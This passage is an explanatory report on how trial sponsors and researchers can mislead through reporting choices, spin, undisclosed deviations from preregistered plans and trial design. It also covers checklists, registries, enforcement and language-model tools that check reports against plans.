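### Whether checklists change what authors report

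Most of the evidence comes from comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. Endorsement may be only a sentence in the instructions to authors. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and used 27 measures of completeness of reporting. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, but the difference was statistically significant on only five at the reviewers' strict 1% threshold.

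One of the five was a total score. The others were the scientific background, the calculation of the sample size, the method of generating the random sequence, and the steps taken to hide upcoming assignments from the staff enrolling patients. The last showed the largest gain, with trials in endorsing journals 81% more likely to describe it adequately. The five don't include the numbers analysed, the interpretation of the results, or participant flow, even though 16 evaluations covered participant flow, as many as for any other item. The clearest gains are in how authors describe their methods, and the evidence is weaker for the items that would stop a company from hiding its dropouts.

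None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may simply have more careful editors. Three of the review's five authors also lead the group that writes CONSORT, though they acknowledge that the data are weak. *Evolution of Poor Reporting and Inadequate Methods over Time* (2017), a later study by Agnès Dechartres and colleagues, examined 20,920 trials. The share with an unclear account of the random sequence fell from 69% in the late 1980s to 31% in 2011–2014. This big improvement again concerns methods, and the study can't show how much of it is due to CONSORT.

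The randomised experiments are more discouraging. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested the use of ARRIVE, a reporting checklist for animal experiments, at the journal PLOS ONE. For a randomly chosen half of 1,689 manuscripts, the journal asked for a completed checklist giving the page where each item was addressed. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then scored the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted.

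No paper complied in full. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items if the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% if it hadn't. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52.1% of the others. The items closest to the app company's tricks barely differed between the groups. About 37% of papers in each group stated how many animals were in each analysis, and only 14% with the checklist and 13% without it explained why they had excluded animals.

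This experiment tested a weak request, because nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts and an author could write down a page number without changing anything. Hair and colleagues mention better results at the Nature journals, which made a shorter checklist compulsory at the first revision, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Journals in some fields still rarely make reporting guidelines compulsory. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* found that only six of 43 family medicine journals required authors to follow CONSORT.

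Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested whether authors revising a trial report would comply better if a website built them a checklist customised to their trial. The 94 reports written with the tool contained 51% of the items assessors looked for, compared with 47% in the other 103 reports. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 2 points worse to 10 points better, so the tool may have helped slightly or not at all. The researchers also had to exclude more than a third of the manuscripts that authors registered, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials.

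Reminding peer reviewers didn't help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which journals reminded reviewers of the most important items, and the published articles were no more complete.

Templates that authors use while writing look more promising than checklists they receive afterwards. *Enhancing reporting through structure* examined trial protocols that master's students wrote before or after their course introduced a template with a place for each required element. With the template, protocols covered 8.2 of 10 core items on average, 1.8 more than without it. The earlier students had already taken a three-hour lesson on the same items, so the template seems to have added something that teaching didn't. But the two groups came from different years, and students have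 less reason than a drug company to leave anything out.

A journal could also use software for the checking. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested language models on published trials, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker finds most of what it is looking for and raises few false alarms. Most models scored above 0.85 at recognising properly reported items, but scores for omitted items rarely exceeded 0.40. This weakness was serious because editors need to know what is missing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are probably out of date.

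### Filling in a table shell

Statisticians on large drug trials usually draft the tables for the final report alongside the analysis plan, and leave the cells blank. They aim to finish before unblinding, when the analysts learn which group got which treatment. Under E9, a 1998 international guideline for drug trials, sponsors should record when they finalised the analysis plan and when they unblinded the data. Patients in the app trial know whether they have the app, but the company could still give its statistician data labelled only "group A" and "group B".

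Suppose the company had drawn up a shell with two rows, and had written "everyone assigned" into the heading. Once the statistician fills in the cells, it looks like this:

| Outcome within 12 months, everyone assigned | Without the app | With the app | Difference per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: hospital admission | 20 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 8 fewer (19 fewer to 3 more) | 0.60 (0.29 to 1.22) |
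| Secondary: any unplanned care contact | 120 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 30 fewer (57 fewer to 3 fewer) | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) |

The table has no row for patients who finished, so it no longer supports the headline that admissions halved. To report that result, the company would have to add a table, and anyone with a copy of the shell could see the addition.

The 40% figure can still be derived from the table, since a risk ratio of 0.60 means a 40% lower risk. But the same row shows that this means 8 fewer patients admitted per 1,000, and that the data are compatible with anything from a 71% reduction to a 22% increase. A press office could still print "cuts admissions by 40%", but a reader with the table could see how weakly the data support it.

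The headline about unplanned care can stand almost unchanged, because the table supports it on both scales and neither confidence interval includes zero effect. The shell adds only the word "secondary" and a row above it showing an inconclusive main result.

A different table shell would have changed which results were reported. Drug trials often include a table for patients who followed the treatment as planned. A row for that group would have shown the halving again, though directly below the figure for everyone. A shell with only the primary outcome would have left out the drop in unplanned care, which may well be real.

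### Registry tables compared with journal articles

ClinicalTrials.gov requires every sponsor that must post results under US law to fill in a partly fixed set of tables. These cover participant flow, patients' baseline characteristics, outcomes and adverse events. For each outcome, the sponsor enters the number of people analysed in each group and explains any shortfall from the number assigned. The sponsor must list all serious adverse events, however rare, and other adverse events above a frequency threshold, which it can set at 5% or lower. There is no field for a conclusion on whether the treatment worked.

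*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* took a random sample of 600 drug trials with results in the registry, looked for matching journal articles, and found none for half of the trials. Where both existed, the registry more often gave a full account of participant flow (64% of trials, against 48% in the articles) and of serious adverse events (99%, against 63%). This is the best evidence that compulsory fields get filled in, because the same sponsors, with the same data, often left out of their articles details that the registry required.

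Articles have word limits, so some of the gap may come from lack of space. Sponsors can also enter wrong numbers in required fields, so complete results aren't necessarily accurate. And the sample contains only trials whose sponsors had posted results. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* instead started from 12,240 cancer trials, whether or not they had reported results. After a median of more than six years, 22.9% had results only on ClinicalTrials.gov, 21.8% only in journals and 15.9% in both. Better table design can't fix the reporting of the remaining 39%, which had no results in either place.

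### Tables for people who have to decide

Registry tables are hard for patients and busy doctors to read. Two other formats present fewer numbers, on a scale that people can use.

The first is the summary-of-findings table from GRADE, a system for rating evidence in systematic reviews and treatment guidelines. The table usually covers no more than seven outcomes, which reviewers should choose for their importance to patients, not for their results. Each row gives the risks with and without the treatment (typically per 1,000 people), the relative effect, the number of participants and studies, and a rating of how certain the evidence is.

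The reviewers calculate the risk with the treatment by multiplying the risk without it by the risk ratio. For the app, 20 per 1,000 times 0.60 gives 12 per 1,000, and the ends of the confidence interval give 6 and 24. The starting risk is an assumption the reviewers choose. A presenter who wanted to impress could use the starting risk of very sick patients, for whom the same ratio gives a much larger absolute benefit, so a good table includes a reason for the starting risk or shows more than one.

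Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman tested the format in *Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding and Rapid Retrieval of Key Information* (2010). In a small randomised trial, they gave people a review with or without the table. On one question about the results, 93% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. On another, the figures were 87% and 11%.

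Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, designed the drug facts box for the public as a counterpart to the nutrition label on food. It explains what a drug is for and who should avoid it. Two columns give the chance of each benefit and side effect, one for people on the drug and one for people on a placebo or another drug. Both columns use the same scale, so an advertiser can't mix relative benefits with absolute harms.

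With H. Gilbert Welch, they tested the box in two randomised trials with about 450 American adults in total. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009) reports both trials. Everyone saw real advertisements for two drugs, but for one group the box replaced the usual page of small print.

One of the trials compared two heartburn drugs, one of which works much better. With the box, 68% of participants chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print. In the other trial, participants read about a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and had to state how much it reduced a particular risk. With the box, 72% answered correctly, compared with 9% without the box. Most people in the comparison group overestimated the benefit, and 65% overestimated it by a factor of ten or more.

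These are very large effects for a change of layout. But the choices were hypothetical, the trials covered only four drugs, and the people who filled in the boxes wanted readers to understand them. The experiments show that readers believe and use what a clear table contains, so a box that listed a flattering outcome would presumably be just as persuasive.

### The words around the table

The presenter still decides how to word the conclusion. Researchers call wording "spin" if it makes a treatment look beneficial even though the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or if it draws attention away from that result. The definition covers both honest enthusiasm and deliberate deception because readers can't tell them apart.

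Isabelle Boutron and colleagues made the first systematic count of spin in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010). They examined 72 such trials published in December 2006 and found spin in 18% of the titles and in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* sorts the methods into three groups. Authors may switch attention to a significant secondary outcome or subgroup, treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or stress a treatment's benefit despite the non-significant result.

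Spin is still common, though the rate varies a lot between fields. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts of trials with a non-significant primary outcome. In the results sections, the most common method was comparing patients with their own condition at the start of the trial instead of with the other group. Many patients get better whatever the dentist does, so this comparison can make a useless treatment look effective. CONSORT requires trial reports to give the effect between groups, but it doesn't forbid such a comparison in the abstract.

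*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports spin in 25 of 71 trials in myeloma, a type of blood cancer. Twenty of the 25 used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging", and 12 emphasised a secondary outcome. None had switched to a different analysis. These trials could have reported the same numbers in a table shell, and readers would still have seen the favourable wording.

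Boutron and colleagues later ran a trial, SPIIN (2014), to test whether spin affects experts. They rewrote abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten abstract. Those who read the originals rated the treatment 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was modest, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to 1.35 points, but these readers were trained to judge evidence and had the main result in front of them.

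GRADE is the only format here that also standardises how the conclusion is worded. Its guidance on wording, which Nancy Santesso and colleagues published in 2020, matches the verb to the certainty of the evidence: a treatment "reduces" an outcome if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as imprecision. Because there were only 32 admissions in total and the confidence interval runs from a large benefit to some harm, they would probably lower the app's rating by two levels, to low. The company would then have to say in its headline that the app "may reduce" hospital admissions. Reviewers still have to judge how many levels to subtract, however, and a company that rated its own evidence could subtract only one and write "probably reduces".

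## Checking the report against the plan

If the app company registers hospital admission as its primary outcome and then publishes a paper about unplanned care contacts, a reader who never opens the registry won't notice the switch. The plan limits the company only if somebody compares it with the paper and the company faces consequences for a mismatch.

### What makes a plan bind

The checker first compares the date the plan was registered with the date the study began. A registry stamps each entry automatically, but the stamp shows only the first date. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined 160 trials in five psychiatry journals that required registration beforehand. Investigators had registered 61 of them after the trials started, 30 at least a year late.

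The checker then needs the version archived before the first patient enrolled, because registries let sponsors edit their entries. If the company replaces admissions with unplanned contacts in month ten, its paper will match the current entry, and only the earlier version will show the switch.

Psychologists' plans can be hard even to identify. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked whether each of 38 plans behind papers with a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* was permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, stored by a third party and clearly the plan for that study. Four did not meet all of these criteria. Two of the four, from the same paper, had so many versions and partial updates that the team couldn't reconstruct the final plan.

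Researchers can prove which version of a plan is the real one by publishing its hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model, used recorded hashes to check changes to its plan. If a change left the requests to the model, the order of the calls and the scoring as they were, the team had to write a note and do a dry run that reproduced the hashes. Any other change needed a new registration.

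It is harder to prove that researchers hadn't seen the data before they registered the plan. A drug trial enrols patients over months, and hospitals record the dates. But a psychologist can run an online experiment in an afternoon, look at the results, register a plan that evening and claim to have collected the data the following week. Unless someone else controls the data, readers mostly have to take the researcher's word. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025) point out in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* that the US Census Bureau often requires an approved research proposal before it releases restricted records.

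Somebody has to compare the report with the plan line by line, which is slow, and peer reviewers rarely do it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Authors could spare others this work by listing every way the final analysis or report departs from the plan. But an author who doesn't disclose these deviations usually goes unpunished, so there has to be a penalty, such as a rejected paper, a published correction or a fine.

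### What happened when someone checked

In late 2015 Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford tested whether leading medical journals would impose such a penalty. *COMPare* (2019) checked all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. The team compared each paper with its pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, its pre-trial registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change. Whenever they found an undisclosed discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

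| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Outcomes added silently, per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

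The papers reported secondary outcomes less reliably than primary ones. The trialists had specified 818 secondary outcomes, and the papers omitted 45% of them. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without labeling them as new.

The percentages for the *BMJ* and *Annals* come from only a few trials, so they don't show that those journals are worse than the others. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days.

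*JAMA*'s editors replied that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. The *New England Journal*'s editors denied ever having required authors to comply with CONSORT, and added that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at both journals also blamed missing outcomes on a shortage of space, which is hard to believe because the papers included several unplanned outcomes.

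The editors of *Annals* objected, more persuasively, that early registry entries are often vague or outdated and that trialists sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Both points are true, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors disclose them, and none of the *Annals* trials had a public protocol for readers to consult instead. A fairer criticism is that the headline figure of 58 out of 67 trials makes no distinction between a forgotten secondary measure and a dropped primary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left at least one primary outcome unreported. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion.

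### How often reports depart from their plans

COMPare covered articles published in famous journals over six weeks. The TARG Meta-Research Group's *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles that had made similar comparisons, almost all in medicine. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, based on 6,314 studies, and that 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome, based on 1,436 studies.

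Those ranges are confidence intervals for the average, and individual fields differ much more. The review predicts that a new article on primary outcomes could find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. Two individual studies found rates near the average. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a change in 130 of 389 trials (33%), and *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials (27%). In the second study, the most common discrepancy was a different time point.

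The TARG group had hoped to count only undisclosed departures from plans registered on time. It couldn't, because most of the articles didn't report whether studies had disclosed their departures, and many didn't report which version of the registration they had used. The few articles that examined disclosure suggest that it is rare, with between 4% and 19% of studies that had an outcome discrepancy disclosing one.

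It is less clear how many of these changes are attempts to mislead. Among the discrepancies that the original checkers could judge, 49% to 66% favoured significant results. Yet in the seven articles that compared studies with and without discrepancies, those with discrepancies were no more likely to contain a significant result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* found that, in stroke trials, omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones, as you'd expect if researchers chose which outcomes to report based on the results. Many other departures are probably due to carelessness or an editor's request for another table, and the reader of a single paper can't tell these from attempts to mislead.

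Undisclosed deviations were also common in psychology. Claesen and colleagues excluded plans that they couldn't clearly identify or that lacked basic details, which left 27 studies. Two followed their plans and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. These papers were among the first to earn the preregistration badge, and their authors had little guidance.

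Larger and later samples show similar results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. It found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the predicted direction. Changing the direction is especially bad because a prediction that can be reversed afterwards can't fail. However, the added and changed hypotheses weren't clearly more likely to be significant than the others. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed deviations and many plans too vague to carry out. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation.

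Undisclosed departures on this scale may explain why *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) found no sign that preregistered studies had less p-hacking than ordinary ones.

### When "preregistered" is only a label

Often nobody has checked whether the main result of a preregistered study comes from its plan, though a reader who sees "preregistered" in the abstract will probably assume that it does. *Psychological Science* awarded its early badges based on a form that authors filled in themselves, and no one reviewed the plans.

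Eyal Peer and colleagues published *How pledges reduce dishonesty* in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with an abstract that described the research as preregistered. In 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman compared only the first of the paper's four experiments with its plan. That experiment tested whether people cheat less on a puzzle task after making various kinds of pledge.

The plan for that experiment included an overall test for any difference among the conditions. The paper reported that test, but the result is weak evidence about pledges, because one of the conditions gave people no opportunity to cheat. The claims about pledges relied on comparisons between particular conditions, and the paper stressed which of these were significant. The plan was unclear about which conditions to compare and how to summarise the comparisons. It also listed several other analyses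 that the paper left out, including one of "brazen" liars who claimed to have solved more than 80% of the problems.

The journal's checklist required authors to report all deviations from the plan. The paper mentioned only one, a mistake in the number of puzzles, and the authors later published a correction explaining the others. Gelman thought the plan had been too vague in some places and too detailed in others, and he didn't accuse the authors of dishonesty. Without a plan, he'd have had nothing to compare the paper with.

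A more embarrassing case involved a paper on the benefits of preregistration itself. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 effects and then repeated one another's experiments. The repeats succeeded 86% of the time. They credited this to rigorous methods, including preregistration, and said they had preregistered their own analyses.

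The team had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the overall analysis behind the title. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer went through the project's records and found that its original purpose was to test whether effects shrink as researchers go on studying them. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice lists several concerns, including that the team chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The team agreed to the retraction because its statements about preregistration were wrong, but rejected the other criticisms.

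Each experiment had a real, dated plan that a reader could have checked. The mistake was to call the work as a whole preregistered because its individual experiments were, and a reader could catch this only by asking which claim each plan covered.

### Good reasons to leave a plan

Following the plan can be a mistake. Sarfati and Vilfort's main example is an experiment on sleep among the urban poor, in which the economists had registered daily net savings as their measure of saving. Participants then made large withdrawals just before the study ended, which lowered net savings regardless of their saving habits. The economists judged that deposits were a better measure and explained why in the paper.

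In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniel Lakens lists five situations that can justify changing the plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing details, false statistical assumptions, and the failure of something the test depended on, such as an experimental manipulation. He argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, so readers need to judge each one separately. If the company's plan calls for a test that gives too many false positives with rare events, switching to a sounder test makes the company less likely to find an effect that isn't there.

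Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton offer authors a standard table for reporting changes in *Best Laid Plans* (2024). It gives the plan's original wording, describes the change, states when and why it happened, and explains how it might affect the reader's interpretation. The app company's table, in a simplified form, might look like this:

| In the plan | In the report | When and why | Effect on the result |
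|---|---|---|---|
| Take admissions from hospital records | Use insurance claims for one hospital | Before comparing the groups; the hospital lost its records | Still inconclusive without that hospital |
| Count everyone assigned | Count only those who finished | After seeing the results; "dropouts got no benefit from the app" | 40% lower (p about 0.15) becomes 50% lower (p about 0.09) |

A reader can accept the first change and ignore the second. The last column matters most because it contains the result the plan would have given. For example, one study that Claesen and colleagues praise excluded four people under a rule that wasn't in the plan, and reported in one sentence that including them changed nothing.

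Sometimes the planned analysis gives a different answer. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of whether language models leave out medical information, has a table listing, for each hypothesis, what the researchers registered, what they ran and how the two differed. For one hypothesis, they had planned to average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty answers. Instead, they analysed individual answers and gave the empty ones from GPT-5.2 a score of 4. The table shows that under the registered rule the hypothesis holds for only five of the six models; the exception is GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.08.

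When researchers disclose a deviation from their plan, the p-value they report is still hard to interpret. Sarfati and Vilfort show how to correct it, based on the fact that researchers report an unplanned result only if the data come out in certain ways. The researcher must state which outcomes would lead to that report, and the correction uses this "deviation set" in the calculation.

Suppose the app company planned to report only admissions, but would have added unplanned contacts if that result had been significant. If the app were useless, the result for unplanned contacts would be significant at the 0.05 level in 5 out of 100 trials, and readers would see it only in those five. The actual p-value was about 0.0285, and a result at least that strong would occur in 2.85 of the 100 trials. So 2.85 of the 5 reported results, or 57%, would be at least as strong as the actual one, which makes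 the corrected p-value about 0.57.

The confidence interval changes too. The usual one runs from 57 fewer contacts per 1,000 patients to 3 fewer. The interval calculated only over the trials the company would have reported runs from about 51 fewer to 9 more, so it includes the possibility of no effect. A result far beyond the threshold would barely change, because the company would almost certainly have reported it anyway.

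No correction is needed when the reason for the change has nothing to do with the data, such as an oversight in the plan or a new statistical method. The approach is weak because the company describes its own deviation set. If it claimed that it had always meant to look at unplanned contacts, the corrected p-value would go back to 0.03. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest testing how much the answer depends on the stated reason. They also suggest that journals agree on default assumptions, such as treating every unplanned result as one that the researcher would have reported only if it was significant.

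### What the law enforces

In the United States, a sponsor that ignores the trial-reporting law can be fined for every day of delay, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first sends a warning, and then a formal notice that gives the sponsor 30 days to post its results. The FDA sent the first formal notice in 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The sponsors that received the early notices posted their results and paid no fine.

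The FDA was still sending noncompliance notices in late 2026. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that Duchesnay and Addex had received them in October. The agency doesn't publicly track who complies, so Oxford researchers do so on the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's website, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*. According to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026), the European Medicines Agency has also launched measures to enforce the publication of results, a move campaigners called unexpectedly swift.

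These efforts concern missing results, which are a bigger problem than switched ones. But the reporting law doesn't cover journal articles, so the app company could still lead its article with unplanned contacts. Checking articles is therefore left to the journals, and COMPare showed how two of the most prestigious ones respond to a complaint. Sending reviewers the registration isn't enough either. The TARG group's *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial that tried this and found no reduction in discrepancies.

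### Handing the comparison to software

If reviewers skip this check because it takes hours, a language model that does it in minutes could help a lot. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements so far. Its program compares the outcomes a sponsor registered before a trial with those in the results the sponsor later posts on ClinicalTrials.gov. The program took the majority answer of three OpenAI models, all now well out of date.

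On 150 trials, the program found 96% of the missing outcomes, 98% of those that sponsors had added, and every outcome that had moved between categories such as primary and secondary. With one of the models, the process took about a minute and a half per trial and cost 30 cents.

The program also looked for changes in how sponsors defined an outcome, and caught 97% of the outcomes that had changed. When it reported a change, it was right 95% of the time. But 84% of the matched outcomes had changed in some way, often only by becoming more precise, so a program that reported a change every time would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the program flagged roughly a quarter of the outcomes that hadn't changed. The human raters saw a model's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

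Registry entries have separate fields for each outcome's title, description and time frame, which makes them easier to compare than journal articles. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether small, free models could tell if a reported outcome matched the primary one, using outcomes that people had already extracted from articles. The best combination was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have scored 79% because most pairs didn't match. Older models trained specifically for the task have done better, though on a somewhat easier version of the data.

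RegCheck, built by Cummins and colleagues, checks whole papers against their plans. The user chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion criteria. The software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, and a language model classifies them as showing a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to tell. The user can click through to the exact quotations. In the team's demonstration, which uses an invented diabetes trial, the tool flags a kidney function cutoff that changed from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

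RegCheck's developers believe it is generally very accurate, but they hadn't published a formal test by July 2026. Testing it is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as a deviation. When Ting, Huang and colleagues (2024) had psychologists and open-science specialists assess the same 25 plans and articles, the two groups agreed on only 72.6% of the judgments. The developers therefore plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with human checkers as often as those checkers agree with one another.

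No current tool can decide whether a deviation from the plan was justified, which usually depends on what the researchers knew when they made it. Users can also choose which of a checker's answers to report. Cummins and colleagues warn that small differences in a prompt's wording or format can change a model's answers, which is one reason RegCheck standardises its prompts. A company using an ordinary chatbot could ask in several ways whether its paper matches its plan, and show the journal only the answer it liked.

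## Choices made before the plan is written

The app company could register its trial on time, follow the plan exactly and still mislead, because it also designed the trial. It might have compared the app with no reminders, even though most pharmacies already send their customers reminders by text. The report would then truthfully show that the app works better than no reminders, but a patient who already gets the texts wouldn't learn whether the app works better than those.

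### Trials that sponsors usually win

Around 2000, several drug companies were selling rival antipsychotics and paying for trials that compared their own drug with a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of such comparisons, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts and had two doctors, who didn't know the sponsors, judge which drug had come out ahead. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of 30 abstracts (90%).

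Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Companies may run such trials only when they expect to win, which could explain a high success rate but not these contradictions. The doctors read only abstracts, so favourable wording may have contributed as well as favourable design. Heres and colleagues searched the full reports for sources of bias and found many. They call this part of their work speculative, and they describe most of the problems as subtle and not as attempts to deceive.

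Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, looked beyond psychiatry. They took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and analysed all 319 that compared two or more active treatments in at least 100 people. Results were favourable for the experimental treatment in about 82% of the industry-funded trials and 63% of the others. After accounting for funding and design type, they found no significant link between registration and favourable results.

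Flacco and colleagues suggest that companies may run better trials, fund only promising drugs, choose flattering designs or leave their failures unpublished, but their study can't separate these explanations. Rivals rarely had a say in the design, since only three of the 319 trials had two companies paying to test their own drugs against each other. The general pattern seems to have continued. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding, and the sponsored ones typically favoured the sponsor.

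In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so neither the promise of the drug nor the choice of rival could explain why sponsors' drugs did better. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved, which is about half the average gap between a drug and the placebo or weakest drug in its trial.

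Unpublished failures seem to explain much of this advantage. When Oostrom added estimates for the missing trials, the advantage shrank by between half and nine-tenths, depending on the assumptions. Recorded design features, such as dose, length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained only about 4% of it. But the confidence interval for that share reaches 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. The method also holds the comparator fixed, which leaves out one of a sponsor's most useful choices. In a separate analysis, Oostrom found that sponsors do test their drugs against weaker competitors.

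### How each choice shows in a protocol

The app company could make any of the choices in this table and report them all honestly.

| Choice | A version that favours the app | What to check in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | No reminders, although text messages are standard | Whether guidelines at the time recommended something better |
| Dose | Daily reminders from the app, weekly ones by text | Whether each arm gets its best dose, with equal rules for changing it |
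| Margin | "No worse" than nurses' phone calls if it leads to fewer than 15 extra admissions per 1,000 | How the margin compares with the benefit of the calls |
| Composite outcome | Any death, admission, emergency visit or call to a doctor | Which component will be most common, and whether each gets its own row |
| Follow-up | Three months, before people start ignoring the app | Whether the time point matches how long people will use it |
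| Population | Only people who used the app happily for a trial month | Eligibility rules and any test period before random assignment |
| Registry entry | "Use of health care" | Whether the measure, metric and time point are missing |

**Comparator.** The best recent count of weak comparators comes from China. In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the control treatments in 453 late-stage cancer drug trials against medical guidelines. Ethics committees had approved the trials between 2016 and 2021. The researchers judged the control suboptimal in 60 trials (13%). In 35 of the 60, earlier guidelines didn't recommend the control for that use. They also cite a study that found a similar problem in the trials behind 16 of 97 US cancer drug approvals.

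All 12 trials with weak controls and public results succeeded, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). You'd expect a weak comparator to make success more likely, but with only 12 trials in one group, the difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that weak comparators are fairly common, but not how often they change the result.

A company can also avoid testing against its rivals' products altogether. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined registered trials by 15 large companies. Even among the trials that compared different active treatments, 47% included only treatments owned by a single company.

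**Dose.** A good comparator is less likely to outperform the sponsor's drug if it is given at the wrong dose. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects without extra benefit. Heres and colleagues found that some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, while the drug's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Trials against olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues describe 20 mg as the most effective dose.

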